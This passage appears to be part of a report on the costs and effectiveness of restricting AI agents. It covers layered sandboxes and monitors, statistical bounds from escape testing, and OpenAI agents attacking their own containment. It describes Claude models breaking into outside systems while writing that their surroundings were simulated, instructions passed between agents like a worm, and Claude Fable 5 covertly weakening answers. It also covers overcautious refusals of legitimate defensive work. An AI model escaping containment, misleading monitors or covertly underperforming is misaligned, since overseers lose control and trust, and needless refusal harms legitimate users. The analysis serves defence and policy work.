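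Refusal training stays with the parameters when they are copied, but users can undo it with a little further training. Removing knowledge is the only restriction considered here that both stays with the model and leaves nothing to restore. Unlearning that only hides knowledge lacks this advantage, because the knowledge is still in the parameters and could be recovered.

The restriction also has to last through ordinary use, because companies often train open-weight models further on their own documents. O'Brien and colleagues imitated this by training their models on harmless text from Wikipedia. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models learned nothing more about the hazardous subjects. A company is therefore unlikely to undo the effect of good filtering by accident.

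Filtering works less well against a determined attacker. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its internet connection, so the developer cannot stop the agent from looking up what the filter removed. The attacker can also retrain the model as many times as money and material allow. Filtering therefore protects mainly against people who lack the expertise to find and recognise the right material, and they may be many of the people a developer worries about.

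The same freedom limits what a developer can do for honest researchers. It can't publish a virology module only for vaccine laboratories, because anyone could copy it. It can instead publish the model without the module and offer the full version only through its own service, where it can check users and monitor their use. A researcher who chose the open model to keep data private or to avoid paying for the service would have to do without the virology knowledge or train it back in.

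## Testing whether the restrictions hold together

Suppose the retailer's agent works in a sandbox, can pay only listed suppliers and runs under a monitor. Each restriction blocks some share r of harmful acts, but whether the restrictions are worth imposing depends on the share all three block together. Testing each one separately can greatly overstate this combined share.

If each of the three layers lets through 10 percent of harmful acts and the layers fail independently, all three fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent, of harmful acts, so the combined r is 0.999.

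Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's failures share a cause, such as someone using a stolen administrator password to switch off all three layers. That cause alone lets through 2 percent of harmful acts. The layers' other failures, about 8 percent each, coincide by chance for about 0.05 percent of harmful acts. The combined r is therefore about 0.98, and 20 times as much harm gets through as when the failures are independent.

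Improving the individual layers without removing the shared cause of failure would hardly help. If the retailer halved each layer's other failures, about 2 percent of harmful acts would still get through. Removing the shared cause would reduce that to about 0.05 percent.

An operator can estimate the combined r without assuming independence by testing each layer on the acts that got past the previous one. Suppose testers attempt 1,000 harmful acts in a simulation and 100 get past the sandbox. The payment limit stops 60 of those, and the monitor stops 20 of the remaining 40. Twenty acts succeed, so r is 0.98. Tested alone, the payment limit and the monitor might each have stopped 900 of the original 1,000, but the acts that get past the sandbox may be harder than most for the other layers to stop.

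Anthropic found a shared cause of this kind when it tested its monitors on the incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 case. That model's reasoning included a long argument that its surroundings were simulated, which misled both the model and the monitor.

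Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the model's commands without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A monitor that sees only the results may therefore make different mistakes from one that also reads the agent's commentary, and a second layer of monitoring needs to make different mistakes from the first.

### Agents that search for openings

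Accidental failures get past three layers only if they coincide, but an agent can attack the layers one at a time and keep whatever access it gains. If each attempt on a layer has a 10 percent chance of success, an agent that must defeat all three at once has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding within 50 attempts. If it keeps its access after defeating each layer, the chance rises to about 89 percent.

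Ending the run after the first failed attempt removes this advantage. The agent then has to succeed three times in a row, which has a 0.1 percent chance of happening. However, this safeguard works only if the operator notices every failed attempt.

An agent's persistence can be a shared cause of failure across layers. Suppose an agent gets stuck in a fifth of its runs. In those runs it defeats each layer half the time, and in the others it never attacks any layer. Each layer still fails in 10 percent of runs overall, but all three fail together in 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent of runs, because the failures are concentrated in the runs where the agent is stuck.

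An agent searching for a way out may also focus on whatever the layers share. The Stack observes that the agents in the Hugging Face incident got out through a package service that OpenAI had deliberately let them use, so the design of OpenAI's sandboxes was not the problem. Stronger virtual machines would have left that service just as exposed.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs an agent 3,000 times and it never escapes. If the true chance of escape is p per run, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

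(1 − p)ⁿ

If the agent escaped in 0.1 percent of runs, 3,000 runs without an escape would happen only about 5 percent of the time. The developer can therefore take 0.1 percent as a 95 percent upper bound on the escape rate. For any test with no escapes, this bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

The test cannot rule out an escape rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean about 1,000 escapes in a million runs. If the true rate were ten times lower, the test would have a 74 percent chance of finding no escapes, and a million runs would still produce about 100. The developer would need about three million runs without an escape to lower the bound to one in a million.

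The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If the developer repeated 30 tasks 100 times each, and every repeat of a task turned out the same way, the 3,000 runs would provide no more information than 30. The upper bound would then be almost 10 percent.

A bound on r must also be based on escapes per attempt, not escapes per run. If the agent tried to escape in only 60 of the 3,000 runs and the sandbox stopped it every time, the results support a value of r of at least about 0.95 for such attempts. The other 2,940 runs did not test the sandbox, but they show that the agent rarely tries to escape, which helps in estimating q, the chance of a harmful act in one task.

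The bound covers only the model and setting that the developer tested. Before its incidents came to light, Anthropic had never tested a cyber-security exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. Clean results from other exercises could not have bounded the risk in that one. In Anthropic's later reconstruction, the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real systems.

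### OpenAI's attack on its own containment

OpenAI assembled teams of agents and told them to look for ways to escape, whereas in an ordinary test the developer waits to see whether an agent tries. It described the exercise in October 2026, after using it to strengthen its defences.

Diario TI reports that the agents attacked isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI gave them code and configuration details and set goals such as reaching an outside server, crossing an internal security boundary, or passing information between environments that should have been separate. The models included the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, according to TechCentral.ie, and the work used hundreds of billions of tokens, roughly as much text as a few million books.

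The agents found configuration errors and previously unknown software flaws. The virtual machine escapes mentioned earlier combined several flaws. Other agents moved between internal systems or reached the internet through services that still had limited outside connections. The messages sent through a shared processor contained only made-up secrets, but they are evidence that isolation can fail even without a network connection.

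OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its systems and contributed fixes to open-source software, including the Linux kernel and several programs for running containers. It also added checks for agents that try to coordinate. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's programmers had corrected the error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they did not release corrected versions until 21 October. Until then, anyone using the released software still had the flaw, so an operator has to test the version it runs.

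In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI ruled out only easy ways to get online that its monitors would miss. There could therefore still be an easy route that the monitors would detect, and safety would then depend on stopping the run in time. TechCentral.ie reports that the monitoring currently catches every attempt to bypass security, which is a stronger claim than the one in OpenAI's statement.

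The agents found fewer flaws as the exercise went on. This is encouraging, but they may simply have found most of the flaws that agents of their ability could find. OpenAI expects future models to discover flaws that are unknown today. Diario TI also cautions that the account is OpenAI's own, not an independent audit. Public records of the flaws and repairs confirm part of the work but don't show how well the whole system holds up.

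A determined attack by capable agents with access to the code, if it finds no way out, is stronger evidence that the restrictions hold than thousands of ordinary runs in which no agent tried to leave. OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power to continue these attacks.

### What Anthropic's first search missed

A developer can also search for past escapes. Anthropic began such a search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and by the next day had identified three incidents involving six runs.

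Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If the risk had been the same in every run, a test of 3,000 runs would have had an 88 percent chance of finding nothing. But the risk was concentrated in a few environments that one partner had built, and four of the six runs attacked the same company. The average over all runs is therefore a poor measure of the danger in a badly configured environment.

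Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August, while it was gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR that had not yet begun. They contained the fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training environments, sub-agent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts (about 2 percent) that the scan flagged. The search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

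Checking whether a search finds the known incidents again is useful, but four incidents are too few to prove much. A search with an 80 percent chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 41 percent of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after it knew about these incidents, so it may work less well on unfamiliar kinds of incident. Planting a few hundred varied, artificial incidents among the transcripts would give a better estimate of how many real ones the search misses.

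Incidents are also harder to explain than to count. On 30 July Anthropic described the first three as closer to operational failures than to model failures, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems were simulated. Anthropic then reran parts of the transcripts with clearer evidence that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acted much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now regards Claude's reasoning as biased and says it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude wrote about its beliefs.

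METR is investigating independently for an initial eight weeks. It has access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

Few developers could afford a search on this scale. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* adds that legal duties to report an incident begin only once a company knows about it. A developer that never searches may therefore have nothing to report. A smaller operator could check a log of every outside connection much more cheaply than full transcripts. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partner could have reviewed their network logs more thoroughly.

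### Whether sandboxing can be enough

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026) considers whether better isolation could solve the problem. Matthew Green is a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who says he is mostly refereeing other people's arguments. In his account of the Hugging Face incident, he stresses ordinary lapses as well as the agents' skill. For example, when OpenAI rebuilt its failed package server in July, it did not fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks.

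Both sides can cite those lapses. Someone who trusts sandboxes can point out that quick repairs might have limited the damage. A sceptic can answer that the sandbox belonged to one of the world's leading AI companies, and that most operators will be less careful with theirs.

Green also worries about the connections between agents. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes on his weblog, Green notes that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared store of software packages, and that these changed what the recipients did. He argues that personal agents connected by e-mail, Slack or shared documents could pass on harmful instructions in the same way. The result would be a worm, a program that spreads by making each system it infects pass it on. Green adds that nobody has yet seen such instructions spread outside a laboratory, though OpenAI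 researchers have shown that models can pass them on.

A test with one agent in one sandbox can't show whether instructions passed between agents will die out or keep spreading, because that also depends on how many agents read them. Suppose 20 other agents read the instructions that each affected agent leaves, and 4 percent of them obey and pass the instructions on. Each affected agent then affects 0.8 others on average, and an outbreak that begins with one agent ends after reaching about five. At 6 percent, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. Cutting the number of readers to ten would then lower the average to 0.6, even if the agents remained just as easy to influence.

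Other security specialists disagree about how far isolation can improve. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, predicts that a virtual machine will not contain an agent. He quotes a tester whose experiment with GPT 5.6-Cyber showed that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much software to attack; even a simulated display gives the agent something more to exploit. The experiment is less informative about virtual machines that a developer has stripped down to contain agents. The anonymous OpenAI security engineer mentioned earlier, whose view also appears in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, considers sandboxing harder than it sounds but still tractable.

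These views are compatible if sandboxes can become much stronger but still not be reliable enough to use alone. OpenAI has adopted that position. It concluded from the July incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models, and it now also monitors them in most settings.

### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, based on such evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop and to deploy. Including development matters because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during training and testing, before any customer had the models.

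A safety case for a training run might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The sandbox has no open connection | An automatic check before every run |
| The agent cannot break out | Attacks by agents at least as capable as the one in training |
| The monitor notices any escape | Staged escapes, some with misleading written reasoning |
| An alert stops the run in time | Timed drills with deliberate false alarms |

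Writing the claims down makes it easier to notice a missing one. On 20 September, OpenAI's monitor detected the agent's internet access, but the run did not stop automatically, so a case that covered only detection would have missed the problem.

On 29 September OpenAI published guidelines that treat safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, but not during deployment. OpenAI recommends attacking the sandbox with intermediate versions of the model in training, so that the attackers are close in ability to the agent the sandbox must contain. It also recommends that developers attack every service the model could access and keep transcripts where nobody can alter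 them.

By late October, OpenAI said it was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training and evaluation could proceed, and that the evidence included large-scale attacks by its own agents. In November it described two safety reviews, one before a model moves from research to employee use and another before release. An internal advisory group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

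OpenAI acknowledges that it is hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An aircraft engineer can often use years of failure records for a part, but a new model has none. A company that writes its own safety case also has a commercial reason to find it convincing. An outside reviewer with the authority to run new tests could reduce that problem, but one who only reads the document would see only the evidence the company chose.

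### When to test again

A more capable model needs new tests even if nothing else has changed, because it may find flaws in the restrictions that its predecessor could not. It may also have more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, but that such access is now routine. Anthropic thinks failures have become less likely but could now do more damage.

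Adding a tool or shared service can require new tests even when the model is the same. If the retailer connects its agent to a shared calendar, strangers may be able to send it instructions through invitations. The retailer should test the calendar together with the agent's existing permissions, because the danger may come from the combination.

Longer tasks give an agent more time to find a way to escape. Suppose 3,000 one-hour runs produce no escape. That puts an upper bound of about 0.1 percent on the hourly risk. If the hourly risk stayed the same, the bound for a 30-hour task would be almost 3 percent. The hourly risk could also rise as the agent runs out of legitimate things to try. Anthropic's seven runs each took about ten hours or more, so one-hour tests would have been a poor guide to them.

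The operator should also retest after a rise in blocked attempts, a newly disclosed flaw in its software, or an incident at another company with a similar setup. After a repair, the count of clean runs restarts for the part that changed. If an agent escapes on run 2,500 and the developer closes the opening, the earlier runs no longer count because they tested a different sandbox. Another 500 clean runs would then support an upper bound of about 0.6 percent on the escape rate.

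## What restriction costs in usefulness and when users leave for less restricted systems

Restrictions may block nearly every harmful act in tests, but an agent that did nothing would pass the same tests. The operator therefore also has to measure u, the usefulness lost per task, and find out how users respond to the loss. Users who find the restricted agent too slow or too cautious may switch to a less restricted system, and the harm may then happen there.

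### Measuring lost usefulness

An operator can measure most of the loss from a restriction by running the same tasks with and without it. The operator counts the tasks the agent refuses or fails to finish, the delay to other tasks, and the time staff spend on approvals and alerts. A developer also has to count the research that stops while it builds the restriction.

The $30 per task in the earlier example might break down as follows for 1,000 tasks:

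| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks refused or failed | 30 tasks worth $500 each | $15,000 |
| Delay | 200 tasks a day late, at $25 each | $5,000 |
| Staff time | 100 hours at $50 | $5,000 |
| Running the restriction (k) | | $5,000 |
| Total | | $30,000 |

A refused task costs less than its full value if someone can do it another way. If an employee could do the 30 refused tasks by hand for $200 each, the refusals would cost $6,000 instead of $15,000, and the total cost would fall to $21 per task.

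Refusal records can understate how much usefulness an agent loses when it is restricted. Customers who learn that an agent refuses a certain kind of request stop making it, so the refusal rate falls even though the agent is no more useful. Comparing how the restricted and unrestricted versions perform on a fixed set of tasks avoids this error.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

The largest known losses are in research. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first so that this work could restart sooner.

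Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That estimate leaves out the engineers' time, the postponed research and the delay in releasing Astra.

During a pause, a developer can use the freed computing power for other work. Suppose two weeks of planned training would use $40 million of computing, and the developer uses the machines for other research worth 70 percent as much. The pause then costs $12 million, plus whatever the developer loses by finishing the model two weeks late. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and its work on products.

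Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that Anthropic's product teams also stopped developing new features while some of their engineers did security work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some of the riskier environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

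Some of these losses came from adding restrictions late. A developer that builds a secure sandbox before starting a project still pays for the sandbox, but doesn't have to halt the project and move it.

### The two versions of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has placed at the Critical level of cyber capability. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore gives most users access to only some of the model's capabilities.

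The public version of Astra can review code for security problems and write repairs, but it refuses to create proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Attackers can adapt these programs, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, but defenders also need them to decide which flaws are urgent and check that a repair works. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

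The safeguards can also interrupt work that has nothing to do with security, especially when an agent runs for a long time. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but if a company's own software connects to the model directly, the task stops. A false alarm that would delay a person at a screen by a minute might therefore make a company lose a night of unattended work.

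In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests that tried to trick it into giving prohibited cyber assistance, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are evidence about r, the share of harmful acts blocked. *Path to Astra* doesn't report how often Astra refused legitimate requests, but OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch.

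A small group of testers has full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Other defenders can apply to Daybreak, an access programme that OpenAI expanded in August.

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue removes the outer safeguards that screen requests to a general model, while Red provides models that OpenAI trained for security work, which refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a test of how often each model responded to requests for advanced work, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

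| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer safeguards barely changed the result, because Sol itself refused almost every request. Blue is more useful for less extreme work, such as analysing malicious software or responding to an attack. Despite its higher completion rate, GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes this partly to shorter and less detailed reports.

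The table also shows that a restriction can affect users unevenly. An online retailer would lose nothing, because it would never make such requests. A specialist who tests systems for flaws would find the ordinary version almost useless for that work, and so has the strongest reason to switch to a less restricted system.

### Displacement in crime

Economists studied this problem in human crime long before it arose with AI. In Ehrlich's replacement effect, new car thieves take the place of jailed ones. If new thieves commit 40 thefts for every 100 the jailed thieves would have committed, prison prevents only 60.

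Criminologists have measured a related effect called displacement, in which offenders respond to a lock or a camera by choosing another target, place or method. In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention and found displacement in 26 percent of 574 observations. In 27 percent they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond what the measure directly protected. In the 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison of overall effects, any displacement to nearby areas tended to be smaller than the reduction in the protected area.

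These results count against the common assumption that blocked offenders go elsewhere. But they may understate displacement between AI systems. A burglar who meets a better lock has to find another house and take new risks there, while a programmer can sometimes switch models by changing a few lines of code. Most people who leave a restricted agent are also trying to finish ordinary work, not commit an offense, so the risk of being caught doesn't discourage them from switching.

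### Adding displacement to the condition

The earlier condition compared the harm avoided, r·q·h, with the cost of the restriction. Now suppose that a share x of the work moves to another system, where the chance of a harmful act in one task is q′ instead of q. The harm avoided per task becomes

(1 − x)·r·q·h − x·(q′ − q)·h

The first term is the harm the restriction still prevents in the share of work that stays, and the second subtracts any extra harm from the work that leaves.

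These figures are only illustrative. In the earlier example, q was 0.001, h was $100,000 and r was 0.9, so the restriction avoided $90 of harm per task. If a fifth of the work moves to a system three times as dangerous as the unrestricted agent, the restriction avoids 0.8 × $90 = $72 of harm on the work that stays and adds 0.2 × 0.002 × $100,000 = $40 of harm elsewhere. The net harm avoided falls to $32 per task, barely more than the $30 cost.

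The break-even point is near x = 0.21. If more than about 31 percent of the work left, the restriction would increase the total harm, even if it cost nothing. The result depends heavily on how dangerous the other system is:

| Risk on the other system | 10% of work leaves | 20% leaves | 30% leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before (q′ = q) | $81 | $72 | $63 |
| Three times as high | $61 | $32 | $3 |
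| Ten times as high | −$9 | −$108 | −$207 |

If the other system is no more dangerous than the unrestricted agent was, the operator loses only the protection on the work that users move there. A $30 restriction would remain worthwhile until users had moved two-thirds of the work.

Displacement also strengthens the case against very strict limits. The stricter version in the earlier example blocked 99 percent of harmful acts and cost $50 per task. Suppose it drives away 20 percent of the work and the milder version drives away 5 percent, in both cases to a system three times as dangerous. The milder version's net benefit falls from $60 to $45.50 per task, and the stricter version's falls from $49 to a loss of $10.80.

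The formula holds only if the tasks users move to less restricted systems are as risky as the tasks that stay, which will often be false. If half of all harmful acts would have occurred in the fifth of tasks that move, and moving doesn't change their risk, the restriction avoids $45 of harm per task instead of $72. If only harmless tasks move and they stay harmless, the restriction still avoids the full $90, and the only losses are those of honest users.

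An operator can estimate x by applying a restriction to a random half of its customers and comparing how much each half uses the agent afterwards. Measuring q′ is much harder, because the comparison would not show where the lost work went.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, the company said Fable would, without telling users, deliberately give weaker answers to requests involving cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. When Fable restricted requests about cyber-security or biology, it openly passed them to a less powerful model.

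*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the limits within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled to lose access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the limits strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

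Anthropic had defended the limit as a way to avoid helping the developers most willing to break its terms. By the next day it had apologised and said it would make the limit visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it adjusted the safeguard.

A hidden limit may reduce displacement, because users who don't know about it have no reason to leave. But it makes each mistaken restriction more harmful. A researcher who receives a weakened answer may spend a week building on it, when a refusal would have let them try another tool immediately. Users also can't report a mistaken restriction that they can't see, so the developer loses its best source of information about u.

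Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, but that could be a large share of one group's work. If AI researchers made one in every thousand requests, and all the affected requests were theirs, the limit would affect 30 percent of their requests. The dispute is good evidence that such users were angry, but Goldman's report doesn't establish how many switched to another model.

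### Users who remove the restriction or work around it

Some users keep the same product but switch off its protections. OpenAI is urging Daybreak customers who use Codex to switch from full-access mode to one that reviews risky actions before they run. It doesn't say how many use full access. Experienced Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in more than 40 percent of sessions. An operator that counts only customers who cancel will therefore miss this unprotected work and underestimate x.

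The best documented case of work moving to a less restricted model is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The company wanted AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a record of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending the models real attack commands. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests.

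The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials it referred to, inside the company. The safeguards on commercial models had obstructed a defence against agents that OpenAI was running without its usual safeguards.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that investigators cannot have tools that refuse to examine malicious code during an attack. He has an interest in the matter, because his company distributes open models. SANS, which trains security specialists, likewise recommends that investigators keep a local model, but bases this advice on the same incident, so the advice does not add a second case.

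Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. The formula supports that view. The work that moved to a less restricted system was defensive, so moving it probably added little or no harm, and the main drawback was the time lost to blocked requests. A company that depends on an unrestricted model still has to provide its own sandbox and monitoring.

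### Competition between developers

A developer that restricts its models or delays a release may lose customers to rivals that do not. Anthropic had promised to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Competition is a plausible reason, though the withdrawal alone doesn't prove it.

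When OpenAI announced a two-week pause in August, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pauses. Both companies have slowed some work but are still developing more capable models.

Competition also affects how long a restriction lasts. OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so each legitimate request that Astra refuses may cost it money. This gives the company a good reason to correct false alarms, but also a reason to loosen safeguards before it has evidence that doing so is safe.

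### How far behind open-weight models are

If a developer restricts a capability that only its own model has, people can't get an unrestricted version elsewhere. The restriction becomes much less effective once an equally capable open-weight model appears. Researchers usually estimate the delay between the closed and open models, called the lag, by finding the earlier closed model whose scores the open one matches.

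In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI measured the lag with an index that combines many tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, covers only cyber-security. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested one Chinese model in April (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The newest estimates are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which compared individual models on 3 December.

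| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks, two models | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

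The estimates differ partly because they use different models and tests, and even one organisation can get different results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for example, also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI regards its result for long attacks as weaker evidence because it ran fewer such tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

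AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for cyber tasks through most of 2025, so that lag has narrowed. Epoch AI had earlier put the general lag at three months, so it shows no similar narrowing. A single figure for all capabilities would therefore be misleading.

An average lag is also a poor guide to sudden advances. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen. The strongest open-weight models it tested matched only closed models from before those jumps. AISI warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps.

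In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, on 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code it chose on the target, while the most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. It completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven out of ten for the best closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

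Price gives users little reason to stay with closed models. Using advertised prices, AISI calculated that Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both models always solved. In the same comparison between Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28.

If the four-to-seven-month lag also applied to Astra's cyber capabilities, open-weight models would match them between January and April 2027. Restricting Astra would therefore delay general access to such capabilities but not prevent it. AISI calls the delay "preparation time", during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws. Those repairs still protect people after open-weight models catch up.

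Whether a restriction is worthwhile can depend on the lag before an unrestricted equivalent appears. Suppose a restriction costs $50 million to set up and prevents $10 million of harm a month during the lag. A four-month lag would mean a net loss of $10 million, and a seven-month lag a net gain of $20 million. Any repairs that defenders make in the meantime would add to the benefit.

The lag matters much less for restrictions on access. A new open-weight model doesn't give anyone the password to the retailer's payment account, and the payment limit works the same whichever model runs the agent. The danger is instead that the retailer will remove the limit.

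### Giving trusted users more access

Verified access keeps restrictions for most users but relaxes them for people who can prove who they are and why they need more access. For Daybreak, OpenAI uses identity checks, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and legal declarations. Since September it has also required hardware security keys for individual accounts. These small devices make a stolen password much less useful.

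In the earlier illustration, 20 percent of work left for a system three times as dangerous. Suppose verified access keeps half of those users by giving them the unrestricted agent, with its original risk, q. The harm avoided still rises from $32 to $52 per task. The programme is worthwhile if its checks cost less than $20 per task, averaged over all tasks. The checks can cost more if these users also do better work with the agent.

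Verification takes time, which is a serious drawback in an emergency. Hugging Face's investigators needed help within hours, too soon for a long application. Daybreak Blue covers the kind of analysis they were doing, but an organisation can use it during an attack only if it was approved beforehand, and small organisations may not apply until they need it.

Others may be unable to afford access. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announces a $1 billion commitment to subsidised access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. The subsidy lowers the price, but OpenAI still decides who counts as a defender. Howard's objection to Anthropic's policy applies here too, because the company that sells the restricted model also chooses who may use its full power.

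Verification also checks only the user, and an honest customer's agent may still exceed its instructions. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry a higher risk of misuse and misalignment, so it advises Daybreak customers to run agents in sandboxes without access to the open internet or sensitive live systems.

### Common minimum rules

If all major developers imposed the same restriction, users could not escape it by switching between them. If common rules reduced the share of work that moves to a less restricted system from 20 to 5 percent, and the risk on that system stayed the same, the harm avoided would rise from $32 to $75.50 per task. In August Anthropic called for the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Each of these conditions is hard to meet, since competition law limits agreements between rivals and no company will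 want to slow down if it can't check that the others have.

Common rules would not cover open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The few users who still left might therefore go to more dangerous systems than before. If the risk there were ten times q instead of three times, the harm avoided would be $40.50, which is still more than $32 but much less than $75.50.

Rules can also favour the companies that help to write them. A large developer can afford monitoring that adds a fifth to its computing costs, while a small one may have to leave the market. Small developers have more freedom to find a cheap method if the minimum standard requires a result, such as no unauthorised outside connections, rather than a particular monitoring system.

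### Restrictions that cost little usefulness

The most direct way to keep users is to choose restrictions that interfere little with their work. A limit on payments to strangers hardly affects an agent that pays the same suppliers every month. Sandboxes that make most approval requests unnecessary also cause little disruption, as do monitors that pause a task instead of ending it.

Some dangers cannot be restricted without hindering legitimate users. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so a restriction strong enough to stop attackers will also hinder defenders. A developer that refuses to hinder legitimate users at all would leave these dangers largely unaddressed.

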